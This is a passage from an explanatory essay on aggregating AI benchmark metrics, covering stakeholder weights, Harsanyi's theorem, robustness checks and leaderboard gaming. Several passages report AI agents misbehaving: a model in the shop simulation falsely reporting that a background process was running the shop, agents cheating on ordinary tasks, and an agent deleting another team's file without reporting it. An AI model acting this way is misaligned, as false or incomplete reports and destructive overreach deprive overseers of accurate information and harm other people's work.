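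This suggests that experienced people can use such a tool sensibly. It doesn't show that they choose better models with it, because the study had no comparison group and didn't check the choices later. Nobody had to agree on weights with someone who wanted different ones. Jung and colleagues warn that users may choose weights that reflect narrow aims or their organisation's biases.

Like Dynascore, other tools let users set weights. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) ranks models by the topics and criteria that each user selects. Reversing a user's criteria produced strongly opposed rankings, which shows that the ranking responds to the criteria, but not that users would be happiest with the top model.

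How much individual tastes differ is harder to say. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, calculated separate rankings for 115 users of the same website who had each voted at least 25 times. The average correlation with the overall ranking was 0.43 with Elo ratings and 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry model, another way of estimating strength from pairwise votes. They conclude that overall rankings fail most users.

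But the data covered 20 models, so a user with 25 votes saw each model only two or three times. Rankings from so few votes would differ widely even if all 115 people had the same taste. Two methods applied to the same votes also gave very different results, which suggests noise. Gârbacea and colleagues tested whether the correlations differed from zero, but it would be better to compare them with the correlations that users with identical tastes would produce by chance.

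Separate scores and user-set weights work well when everyone can act on their own ranking. They don't settle the dispute between the buyer and the regulator, because their rankings put different models first, A and C, and the company can install only one.

### Comparing one party's score with another's

Averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the two parties' scores, because both parties use weighted sums of the same values. C wins because replacing A with C raises the regulator's score by 0.288 and lowers the buyer's by only 0.138. Averaging treats the two scores as if they were in the same units.

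The two numbers are on the same scale only because each party's weights add up to 1. This assumes that going from the worst anchor to the best on all three metrics at once matters equally to both parties. If it mattered more than about 2.1 times as much to the buyer as to the other party, the average would favour A.

According to Harsanyi's *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), adding up people's utilities requires comparing differences in utility, such as whether one person gains more than another loses. Maximin, the rule of making the worst-off person as well off as possible, instead requires comparing levels of utility, to identify who is worst off.

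Subtracting 0.2 from all of the regulator's scores changes neither the regulator's preferences nor the order of the averages, since each average falls by 0.1. But maximin now picks C, because the lower of the two scores becomes 0.31 for A, 0.433 for B and 0.593 for C. Choosing B under maximin therefore depends on a judgement that the buyer is worse off with C, at 0.593, than the regulator is with B, at 0.633. It is hard to say what being worse off means for a regulator, who doesn't use the model and acts on behalf of other people.

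One common fix is to rescale the scores so that each party's favourite gets 1 and its least favourite gets 0. A and C then tie at an average of 0.50, and B gets 0.46. But this is min-max scaling, so the averages depend on which models are included. Adding model D from the earlier examples, which both parties like least, changes them to 0.59 for A, 0.67 for B and 0.82 for C.

Harsanyi thought that philosophers and economists had exaggerated the difficulty of such comparisons. People make them when they consider which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket, and their answer may be wrong without being meaningless. Evaluators can make the comparison easier by asking what each gap consists of, because lost revenue for the buyer and injuries to the public are easier to compare than 0.138 and 0.288.

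### Harsanyi's theorem and the objections to it

The best-known argument for adding up utilities comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It concerns lotteries, which are choices with known chances of different outcomes. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out its three conditions:

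- Each person's preferences follow expected utility theory. The person gives every outcome a number, called its utility, and prefers the lottery with the higher average.
- The overall preferences, which rank lotteries for the group, follow expected utility theory too.
- If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, it is at least as good overall. If someone also finds it better, it is better overall.

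It follows that the overall preferences rank lotteries by a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

The example shows why these conditions rule out maximin. A coin toss between A and C gives the buyer an average of 0.661 and the regulator 0.654, while B gives them 0.659 and 0.633. If the scores are utilities in Harsanyi's sense, both parties prefer the coin toss to B. But under expected utility theory, an overall ranking that puts B above both A and C must also put B above a toss between them, so it would overrule both parties.

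The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that these utilities describe how people choose between gambles and may not measure how well off people are. According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, the philosopher John Broome calls this the standard objection.

It applies to the example because the buyer's scores came from questions about how much each improvement is worth, not about gambles. The buyer prefers the coin toss by only 0.002. A more cautious buyer might judge a gamble by the geometric mean of its scores, which would give the toss a score of 0.658. That buyer would prefer B, so the parties would no longer agree.

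Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" had no exact scale before decision theory supplied one, so Harsanyi was free to adopt utility as the scale. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) instead add assumptions to the theorem to support a utilitarian reading of it. Under either defence, scores from swing questions are still not utilities, so an evaluator who wants to rely on the theorem has to ask both parties about gambles.

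The theorem also doesn't determine the weights in the sum, as Greaves accepts. C wins if the buyer has less than about 68% of the influence, and A wins above that. B doesn't win at any split, for much the same reason that it couldn't win a weighted sum of success and safety.

The third condition has critics as well. The economists Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont argue that we should defer to people's tastes but not to their factual beliefs. Two parties might both support a purchase because they trust the same misleading safety test, and their agreement would be poor evidence that the purchase was a good idea.

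Others reject the condition because they think equality matters in itself. After the coin toss, the parties get either 0.73 and 0.51 or 0.593 and 0.798, while B gives them 0.659 and 0.633. Someone who values an even result can choose B even though both parties would prefer the coin toss. This is the strongest argument for B, but it still requires comparing the two parties' levels.

### Votes, floors and shared claims

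Other methods, such as voting, avoid comparing the sizes of the parties' scores. But when two parties rank the models in opposite orders, voting gives no answer, because every model gets two Borda points and every majority contest is a tie. With more parties, Arrow's theorem applies to their rankings as it does to rankings by metric. The result also depends on who counts as a separate voter. If a second company with the buyer's ranking joins, A wins by two votes to one.

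The parties can divide the decision by agreeing on a floor, which is a minimum score on one metric. Suppose the regulator requires at least 60% on safety and the buyer chooses freely among the models that pass. That excludes A, and the buyer picks B. With a floor of 65%, only C passes. Nobody has to judge whether the buyer's loss is bigger than the regulator's gain, but whoever sets the floor has most of the power. This method suits cases where one party has clear authority over one metric, as a safety regulator often does.

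The parties can also publish only the claims that hold under all their weights. The buyer and the regulator disagree about every pair among A, B and C, but both rank all three above D, which scores 0.35 with the buyer's weights and 0.45 with the regulator's. Pareto dominance would only place B above D, because D is safer than A and solves more tasks than C. Any third party whose weights are a weighted average of the buyer's and the regulator's must also rank D last.

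Two recent evaluations make claims of this kind, though the researchers chose the range of weights themselves and didn't ask stakeholders. *Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive* (2026) tested models on adding logging statements to programs in several languages. Gemini-3.1-Pro came first and Claude-Sonnet-4.6 second in every language under all 512 sets of weights, but the order of closely matched models in the middle of the ranking depended on the weights. All 512 sets kept the same basic order of priorities, so the claim doesn't apply to someone with different priorities.

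*Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) measured how far models change their style of expression in response to a prompt. The same four models came top under every combined score the researchers tried, but the order of the first three depended on the weights. People who prefer different weights can therefore agree that these four models are the best, but not on which one is best.

Reuel and colleagues used a similar approach to decide how to judge benchmarks. They interviewed more than 20 people from five groups: policymakers, model developers, benchmark developers, model users and researchers. They then scored benchmarks only on criteria that they and their interviewees agreed on. They separately listed questions whose right answer depends on the context, such as whether a benchmark should be general or specific. The five groups didn't include people who are affected by AI but don't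 use it or work on it, and those people might have disagreed with the criteria.

Claims that hold under every party's weights are safe but sometimes uninformative. The more the weights differ, the fewer such claims there are, and a buyer still has to choose between the models that remain unranked.

### From choice experiments to weights

H-Bench is a proposal for building many groups' preferences into one benchmark. In *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking*, Philip Waggoner describes how it would turn choices into weights:

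1. Members of each group take part in a choice experiment like the one described earlier.
2. A statistical model estimates a utility for each level of each metric, such as 50%, 70% and 90% success.
3. For each group, the utilities of a metric's levels are added up to give one number for that metric.
4. A curve turns that number into the group's weight for the metric.
5. The groups' weights are averaged, with each group counting according to its influence.

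Step 3 doesn't work. A choice experiment reveals only the differences between the levels of a metric, so the analyst has to choose a zero point for each metric. A common convention, called effects coding, makes the utilities of a metric's levels add up to zero. Here are invented estimates for the buyer under that convention:

| Metric | Utility of worst, middle and best level | Sum | Range | Weight from range |
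|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | −1.2, 0, 1.2 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Safety | −0.2, 0, 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Cost | −0.6, 0, 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

Every sum is zero, so every metric gets the same weight whatever the buyer prefers. In conjoint analysis, analysts usually divide each metric's range, the difference between its best and worst levels, by the total of the ranges, which recovers the buyer's weights.

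Waggoner mentions normalising the levels but doesn't say which convention to use. Setting the worst level to zero gives sums of 3.6, 0.6 and 1.8, which produce the right weights only because each metric has three evenly spaced levels. Testing safety at five levels instead of three would raise its sum from 0.6 to 1.0. Setting the best level to zero makes the sums −3.6, −0.6 and −1.8. Applying the exponential curve, one of the three Waggoner suggests, to these sums gives weights of 0.04 for success, 0.74 for safety and 0.22 for cost, which is close to the opposite of what the buyer wants.

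Using the range fixes this, but as with swing weights, the anchors then have to match the best and worst levels in the experiment.

Another problem is that the exponential and logistic curves don't meet Waggoner's requirement that multiplying all of a group's utilities by the same number leave its relative weights unchanged. This matters because the size of estimated utilities partly reflects how consistently people answer. Even with ranges and a straight line, a group that answers more consistently gets more influence unless each group's weights are first scaled to add up to 1. If the buyer's ranges add up to 4 and the regulator's to 1.6, the buyer has 71% of the influence even though the two groups nominally count equally, and A wins instead of C.

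H-Bench would also update the weights over time. One part of the update moves them towards the groups' latest preferences. The other part responds to the models' results. In the version that Waggoner calls common, this second part tends to lower the weights of metrics with above-average results and raise the others. That would move the weights away from the groups' preferences, unless the evaluators switched it off.

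These faults can be fixed, and asking each group about concrete trade-offs is a good idea. But Waggoner reports no empirical results, so nobody yet knows whether the method gives stable weights or whether the groups would accept the ranking.

### Who sets each group's influence

Any method that averages the groups' weights needs a number for each group's influence. Waggoner suggests that this could be based on population size or institutional priority, which could give very different numbers. Using population size would usually give the people who might be harmed by a model far more influence than the companies buying it, because there are far more of them.

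*The Last Vote* (2025) proposes a formula for dividing influence among seven groups, including industry, regulators, technical experts and affected communities. Each group gets a score with terms for its expertise and impact, and its share of the influence is e raised to that score, divided by the total for all seven. A group that scores two points more than six equal rivals gets 55% of the influence. The formula is less impartial than it looks, because somebody has to rate each group's expertise. The multipliers on the terms can also differ from group to group, so whoever chooses them can produce almost any division of influence.

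People may also misstate their preferences to influence the score. If the buyer knows that the weights will be averaged and claims to care only about success, the averaged weights become 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05, and A wins. If the regulator then claims to care only about safety, A and C tie at 0.65, and cost no longer counts, although both parties care about it. Choice experiments make exaggeration harder, but a group that understands the method can still choose strategically.

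Each stakeholder's weight should at least be fixed before anyone sees the results. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied AI judges that score travel plans for groups of two to eight people. They made 55 versions of each of 60 plans, changing the wording or order but not the content. When the judge Gemini-3-Flash set the travellers' weights, they varied between versions of the same plan. In groups of eight, this moved a plan's score by 14% of a standard deviation on average. For the better plans, replacing the judge's weights with equal ones reduced the variance of the scores from 0.96 to 0.72.

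The unstable weights explained only 2–7% of the total variation, but they matter more when a plan pleases some people much more than others. The same is true of the three models. Moving ten percentage points of influence from the regulator to the buyer lowers C's average by 0.020 and raises B's by only 0.003, because the two parties score B almost equally.

Zheng and colleagues fix the weights in advance by estimating how much each person is likely to sacrifice. This makes the scores steadier, but giving more influence to people who sacrifice more is also a value judgement.

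Branford and Kraft (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that the deeper problem is who sets the terms of evaluation. A few well-funded institutions create the most popular benchmarks, which then influence what researchers work on, which models companies buy and what the public believes about AI. Few of the many people who have to follow these standards can contest them. They call this an avoidable structural injustice, meaning that it arises largely from ordinary, well-meant actions and that powerful organisations could change it but don't.

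They anticipate the objection that anyone can publish a benchmark, and reply that few become standards and that a researcher who ignores the established ones risks being ignored. They also doubt that open voting sites such as LMArena are democratic, because people can only vote in a fixed format, with no chance to debate, and companies use the votes to improve their own products.

Their evidence that influence is concentrated is stronger than their evidence about the effects of that concentration. They cite a study of 20 question-answering datasets in which several had too many questions about men and Western places. But they don't measure how much a different set of evaluators would change the models that companies build. They want diverse groups to debate and decide on evaluations locally, but they don't say what should happen when those groups still disagree.

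The best reply is that shared standards also protect weaker parties. A small laboratory can use a well-known test to show that its model matches a famous company's. With only local evaluations, buyers who couldn't afford to run their own would have to rely on reputation and advertising. Branford and Kraft themselves accept that science needs some shared standards.

This is a good defence of shared tests, but it doesn't justify a single set of weights. Publishers can release every metric's results and let each group apply its own weights with almost no extra work. Sharing the power to decide what gets measured is much harder. Most popular benchmarks for language models test only English, and a community whose language no test covers gains nothing from choosing its own weights.

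## Checking what the score hides and how stable it is

Before relying on a combined score, a buyer should check what it hides and how easily its ranking changes. In the earlier example, models A and C have opposite strengths but tie at 0.65 when success and safety are weighted equally.

### Equal totals, different behaviour

An average over users can hide a loss for one group. Suppose 90% of a service's requests are in English and 10% are in Welsh. One model solves 85% of requests in each language. Another solves 90% in English and 40% in Welsh, so it also averages 85%. If its developer raised the English score to 95% and let the Welsh score fall to zero, the average would rise to 85.5%.

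In *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026), seven AI models and a group of human experts ran a simulated online clothes shop. The combined score is 0.7 × business + 0.2 × reliability + 0.1 × continuity. Business measures the growth of the shop's assets, reliability covers prompt shipping and the handling of returns, and continuity is the share of working periods in which somebody was running the shop. The human experts and the best model got almost the same total.

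| | Business | Reliability | Combined score | Runs above the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.599 | 0.944 | 0.708 | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.614 | 0.852 | 0.700 | 49% |

DeepSeek earned slightly more, but the people gave clearly better service, so the better result depends on whether the owner cares more about profit or complaints. The human lead also depends on which attempts are counted. In three of the 33 human results, a later attempt replaced an earlier one, in two cases after coaching. Counting the earliest attempts instead lowers the human average to 0.656, below both DeepSeek and Claude Opus 4.8.

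Averages over runs can hide severe failures. When the models ran the shop for a full simulated year, Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 0.496 over nine runs. It averaged 0.799 in five of them and about 0.1 in the other four, where it wrongly reported that a background process was running the shop and then waited. The overall average looks like steady but mediocre work, so an owner needs to know about those four runs more than about the average.

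*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) collects similar cases from AI agents that help maintain industrial equipment. Letting one agent's planning model reason at length raised the agent's clarity score from 61% to 92% and made it about a fifth slower. Its retrieval of data didn't improve, and its overall average stayed about the same. Two teams of agents, organised differently, passed about the same number of single questions, but one took 4.2 times as long on follow-up questions because it didn't reuse earlier results.

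They also compare two ways of looking up background knowledge. A single search gave 50–68% accuracy within 20 seconds. Repeated searches gave about 90%, but took around two minutes and used 4.5 to 10 times as many tokens. An accuracy score shows the improvement but not the extra time and tokens. The comparison used only ten scenarios, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

### Capability and cheating

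The leading models of November 2026 show that a capability score can leave out how often a model cheats. Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Neon third that month, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Its index penalises some rule-breaking within individual tests but has no separate metric for cheating. In December, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The tracker gives the rates for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. The rate for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from a Ukrainian news report on the results, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

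| Model | Place at Artificial Analysis | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 | 4.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2 | 0.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3 | 8.0% |

The top two change places. On 1,000 unattended tasks like those in the test, Fable 5.2 would cheat about 41 times and GPT-6.2 Astra about eight times. A programmer who reviews every change might still prefer Fable 5.2, the more capable model, but a company that leaves agents working overnight has good reason to prefer GPT-6.2 Astra.

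The cheating rate is an average too. The test in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would get 4%, and so would a model that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. A user could avoid the first model's cheating by not giving it one kind of task, but that wouldn't work for the second. The incidents also differ in severity. In one that Faisal describes, an agent freeing up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

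### Dominance, then weights

It helps to do the checks in a fixed order, because the early ones can make later ones unnecessary. The order used here is:

1. Look for dominance.
2. Vary the weights.
3. Drop each metric in turn.
4. Change the scale and the formula.
5. Resample the test items.
6. Report the range of ranks that each model gets.

The dominance check comes first because it needs no weights. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both score better than Gemini 4 Neon on capability and on cheating, so a buyer who cares only about those two metrics can drop Neon, though one who also counts cost might keep it. In the running example, this step removes D, which B dominates.

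For the remaining models, the evaluator varies the weights. The starting weights here are the average of the buyer's and the regulator's, 0.4 on success, 0.4 on safety and 0.2 on cost (with cost anchors of $4 and $0), which rank the models C, B, A. If the cost weight stays at 0.2 and success gets weight s, safety gets 0.8 − s, and

V(A) = 0.42 + 0.5s

V(B) = 0.646

V(C) = 0.895 − 0.5s.

A and C change places when s passes 0.475, so moving less than a tenth of the total weight from safety to success is enough to change the winner from C to A.

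The evaluator can also vary all three weights. C comes first for 70% of all possible sets of weights, A for 28% and B for 2%. These shares treat every set as equally plausible, including ones that put nearly all the weight on cost, so they don't describe any actual buyer. Asking which weights the buyer can rule out is more useful. If the buyer is sure that cost should get a weight of 0.2 and success at most 0.45, the order is always C, B, A.

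Raghuvanshi and colleagues tried two other sets of weights for their shop score. The first raised the weight on reliability to 0.4 and lowered the weight on business to 0.5, and the second put all the weight on business. The top four models and the last one kept their places under both sets. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, in fifth and sixth place, swapped places under the first set.

The ranking is essentially stable, as they say, but changing the weights could hardly have altered it. Every model got a perfect score for continuity. On both of the other metrics, each of the top four beat every model ranked below it, and Muse Spark 1.2 came last. Dominance therefore fixes the order of 20 of the 21 pairs of models. Only Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol can swap, which happens when the business weight falls below about 0.59.

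A test of weights can also miss a change in the ranking if it tries too narrow a range. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, where the order of the top three models depended on the weights, compared ten scoring rules. DeepSeek-V3.2 came first under every rule that combined several metrics, and Gemma-3-27B replaced it only when a single metric decided the ranking.

The published scores explain why. Gemma is slightly better on the two metrics that measure how far a model switches to stating its own views. DeepSeek clearly leads only on the third weighted metric, which measures how far the meaning of an answer shifts with the wording of the question. Every combined rule gave that third metric a weight of at least 0.2. If the other two keep their relative weights, Gemma takes the lead once the third metric's weight falls below about 0.17, just outside the range the researchers tried. They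 are right not to name a winner, because the ranking depends on this weight and they suspect that the metric partly picks up changes of topic. They suggest recalculating it or reporting it separately.

### Dropping metrics and changing the formula

Researchers often summarise such checks with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings of the same models pair by pair:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

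Kendall's tau is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With three models there are three pairs, so swapping two neighbours gives (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. With 13 models there are 78 pairs, and the same swap gives (77 − 1) / 78 = 0.974. A swap at the top changes tau as much as a swap at the bottom, so a value of 0.974 could mean that the winner has changed.

These are the results of the third and fourth checks for the invented models. After dropping a metric, the evaluator rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1.

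| Change to the score | A | B | C | Order | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.620 | 0.646 | 0.695 | C, B, A | 1 |
| Drop success | 0.433 | 0.663 | 0.892 | C, B, A | 1 |
| Drop safety | 0.767 | 0.663 | 0.558 | A, B, C | −1 |
| Drop cost | 0.650 | 0.620 | 0.650 | A and C tie | – |
| Move the zero point for cost to $2.50 | 0.560 | 0.616 | 0.680 | C, B, A | 1 |
| Use a logarithmic cost scale | 0.570 | 0.596 | 0.670 | C, B, A | 1 |
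| Use a geometric mean | 0.579 | 0.644 | 0.647 | C, B, A | 1 |
| Use a harmonic mean | 0.542 | 0.642 | 0.598 | B, C, A | 0.33 |

C's lead depends mostly on safety, so before choosing C, the buyer should check that the safety test measures what matters to them. The cost scale hardly matters with these weights. The formula matters more, because C's lead over B almost disappears under the geometric mean, and B wins under the harmonic mean.

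*FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) did the same with a benchmark in which 13 models use data tools to answer financial questions. The overall score is the plain average of nine metrics. Dropping any one metric swapped at most one pair of models (tau of 0.974 or higher), and five of the nine drops left the ranking unchanged. Replacing the average with the median swapped one pair in the middle of the ranking.

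Dropping one of nine equally weighted metrics is a mild test of stability. It raises the weight of each remaining metric only from 11.1% to 12.5%, so it doesn't show what happens if one metric matters much more than the rest. GPT-5.4 came third overall but had the best score for correct final answers, 3.00 out of 5, against 2.65 for the overall leader, Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 would come first if correctness had more than about 48% of the weight and the other eight metrics shared the rest equally. Someone who needs correct financial figures could easily want to weight correctness that heavily.

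Changing the judge affected the ranking more than dropping a metric did. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the 13 models, graded six of the nine metrics. When Cao and colleagues replaced it as judge with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, tau fell to 0.949, and Sonnet moved from second place to third, behind GPT-5.4.

### Resampling the test

A ranking also depends on which tasks are in the test. The usual check is a bootstrap. For a test with 100 tasks, a computer draws 100 at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates every model's score on that draw and repeats the process, say 1,000 times. The computer must score all models on the same draw each time, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers all their scores together.

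Suppose A, B and C are each tested on 100 tasks and 100 safety requests, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the tests were repeated many times and scored with the starting weights, B would overtake C in about 9% of the repetitions and A would overtake B in about 23%. With both tests ten times as long, A would overtake B in about 1% of the repetitions.

Many published rankings do worse than this. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to rule out luck in the choice of questions. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, about a tenth of what their test required. Neighbours are bound to be close on a list of 395 models, but models a hundred places apart may still differ clearly.

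They also show where the uncertainty comes from. If a benchmark with n questions has weight w, it adds

w² × (variance of one answer) / n

to the variance of the combined score. In one case, they combined the maths test GSM8K (1,319 questions) with MMLU (14,042 questions) at equal weight. GSM8K accounted for 91% of the variance, so adding questions to MMLU would hardly have made the ranking more certain. An evaluator with money for more questions should usually spend it on the shortest test with a large weight.

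Resampling questions shows only how the ranking might differ on another test of the same kind. Neuhof and Benjamini find in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* that rankings vary substantially between MMLU's subjects. Someone who plans to use a model for a subject outside the test therefore faces more uncertainty than resampling questions suggests.

Patel and colleagues propose judging a ranking by how well it predicts the ranking on new tasks. In a competition for AI agents, the public and hidden rankings correlated at 0.69 among 20 teams in the planning track and at −0.13 among 13 teams in the execution track. With so few teams, the true correlation in the execution track could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.64 to 0.45. Their proposal is sensible, but they haven't yet tested whether it leads to better choices.

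### Rank ranges

The last step is to report each model's best and worst place across all the reasonable variations. Each of the invented models comes first under some variation and last under another, so nobody can rank them without choosing particular weights and a formula. If the formula is a weighted sum with a cost weight of 0.2 and a success weight of at most 0.45, each model keeps the same place.

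*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) shows how widely scores and rankings can vary even when the questions and weights stay the same. Twelve open-weight models answered 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 set-ups, which differed in the order of the options, the wording of the prompt and the method for reading the answer. One model, gemma4-31b, scored between 31% and 89% depending on the set-up. Four of the 12 models came first under at least one set-up, and eight reached the top three.

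Ranges like these depend on the extremes, so it helps to report how often each result occurs as well. Two models took first place in 24 of the 26 set-ups. The other two models won once each, one by a single question and the other by three. The set-ups aren't equally relevant to every user, although Parupudi calls them all equally defensible. Two of them ignore the model's written answer and pick the option to which it assigns the highest probability. A buyer who will only read written answers can leave those two out.

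Changing the test conditions can alter a ranking more than changing the weights. In the shop study, the ranking under reliability-heavy weights had a tau of 0.90 with the original ranking. The ranking for the full simulated year, which also used different software to run the agents, had a tau of only 0.52 with the original.

### Why stable rankings can mislead

Weights hardly matter when the metrics are strongly correlated, because every weighted average then gives much the same ranking. A score built from five similar coding tests would rank models in nearly the same order under almost any weights, and would still measure only coding. That stability is useful to someone who wants a coding model, but changing the weights can't reveal anything about a quality that none of the tests measures.

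The combined score in the shop study leaves out cost, but Raghuvanshi and colleagues report the price of a typical short run for four of the seven models.

| Model | Combined score | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.668 | $7.50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.629 | $31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.552 | about $1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.538 | about $1 |

Claude Fable 5 ranked third of the seven models under all three sets of weights. But Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher and cost about a quarter as much, so a buyer who cares about cost has no reason to choose Fable 5 for this job.

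The only remedy is to ask which qualities the score leaves out and find even rough evidence about them. People who will use the model or be affected by its mistakes are the most likely to notice a missing metric.

### What to publish

Anyone who publishes a combined score should also publish the result on each metric. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats the separate results as the main finding and the combined score as a convenience. It tests AI agents on ten psychology experiments in a web browser. The score has three levels: whether the agent finished the experiment, how accurate it was, and whether its data show the patterns typical of people.

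They also give reasons for their weights of 0.15, 0.35 and 0.50. Finishing gets the least weight because it is only a precondition, and the human-like patterns get the most because they are what the benchmark adds to existing tests. These reasons justify the order of the weights better than the exact figures, but stating them lets readers challenge them. Publishers should also state the anchors and the formula, because readers can't work out the exchange rates without them.

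A combined score needs a published rule for handling missing results. Fernandez and colleagues count a task as zero if the agent crashes before returning any data, because leaving the task out of the average would reward a model for abandoning tasks it does badly. They also report the score that random behaviour would get, which gives readers a meaningful low point for comparison.

Evaluators should report each score with an interval and a rank range, and say which sources of variation these cover, such as the choice of questions, repeated runs or different judges. If they applied a floor, they should publish its level and the models that failed it. They should also report the number of severe failures separately, as in "four of nine runs collapsed".

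When cost matters, a Pareto chart is often better than putting cost into the score. It plots score against cost, with a line joining the models that no other model dominates. In the table above, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 are on the line and Claude Fable 5 is below it. GPT-5.6 Sol is on the line only if it is slightly cheaper than Gemini, and we can't tell from the rounded prices. The buyer can then decide whether Opus's 0.116 lead over Gemini on the shop score is worth an extra $6.50 per run. The chart should also list the models without a price, because they could change the line. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, scored higher than Opus and would push it off the line if it cost less than $7.50.

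### When to give no single number

Evaluators shouldn't report a combined score when a higher value on one of the metrics isn't always better. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* warns against reading its ranking as a list of better and worse models, because a system that readily offers opinions may suit someone drafting an argument but be dangerous for someone checking drug interactions. Evaluators should also withhold the score if they have no evidence on a quality that could rule a model out, such as safety in a medical product.

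The most common case is a disagreement about weights that changes which model wins and that nobody has the authority to settle. The publisher can then explain how the choice depends on the weights, which gives a buyer more information than the total scores do. For the three invented models, with a cost weight of 0.2, C is the better choice if success should have a weight below 0.475, and A is better if the weight should be higher.

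## How developers game a combined score

Once a score influences which models people buy, developers work to raise it, and they can sometimes do that without making a better model. Varying the weights and resampling the questions don't account for this, because both treat the models as fixed.

Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its usual wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is a little too strong. If buyers look at task success and a developer responds with a model that solves more of their tasks, the target has worked. A target fails when the measure is easier to raise than the thing it stands for.

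Developers have four main ways to raise a combined score cheaply:

- They move effort to the metric that is cheapest to raise.
- They train on the test questions, or on material very like them.
- They test many variants of a model and publish only the best result.
- They neglect qualities that the score leaves out, which have a weight of zero.

With weights of 0.4 on success, 0.4 on safety and 0.2 on cost, the invented model A scores 0.620 and C leads with 0.695. A's developer can't catch up by improving success alone, because going from 90% to 100% would add only 0.04. Raising safety from 40% to 59% would add 0.076, just enough to pass C, and a little extra training to refuse anything suspicious might achieve it. If that training also makes A refuse many harmless requests, and the success test contains none like them, the score won't show it.

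Shifting effort to the metric that is easiest to improve isn't wrong in itself. If the safety metric had counted both kinds of error, and the weights had reflected what buyers want, the easiest improvement would also have been the best one.

### The best of many variants

The best-documented case is from Arena, where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these comparisons and 243 models. They found that a few companies tested many unreleased variants at once and published a score only for the one they released. Meta had 27 variants on the site in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4. Google had 10 between January and March, and academic laboratories had none. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the site, and they disclose that Cohere's experience there prompted the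 study.

Testing many variants helps even if they are all equally good, because every measured score includes some luck and the highest is usually a lucky one. With normally distributed errors, the best of two scores exceeds the truth by 0.56 standard errors on average, the best of ten by 1.54 and the best of fifty by 2.25. For closely matched models on an Elo scale, the standard error is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. That gives these average gains from luck alone:

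| Equally good variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues report bigger gains from a simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. Their summary gives about 100 points for 10 variants, while the detailed account gives about 50 points for 20. Arena replied that such numbers depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. Arena put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. That is close to the 14 points in the table, which makes it plausible for equally good variants.

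The researchers also ran a real test, submitting two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Arena objected that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who can publish only the higher score benefits from this noise. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between, and part of that gap may reflect a real difference between the versions.

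Fresh votes after release remove the luck, but not the real differences in how much Arena's voters like each variant. Arena sees this as a benefit because it helps developers find their best models. But it is a benefit only if votes match what buyers need, and Jung and colleagues' results on maths answers show that they don't always.

In a statement quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference. Arena then added the version that people could download. More votes on the first entry would have confirmed its score but not fixed the problem, which was that the entry was a different model from the one people could download.

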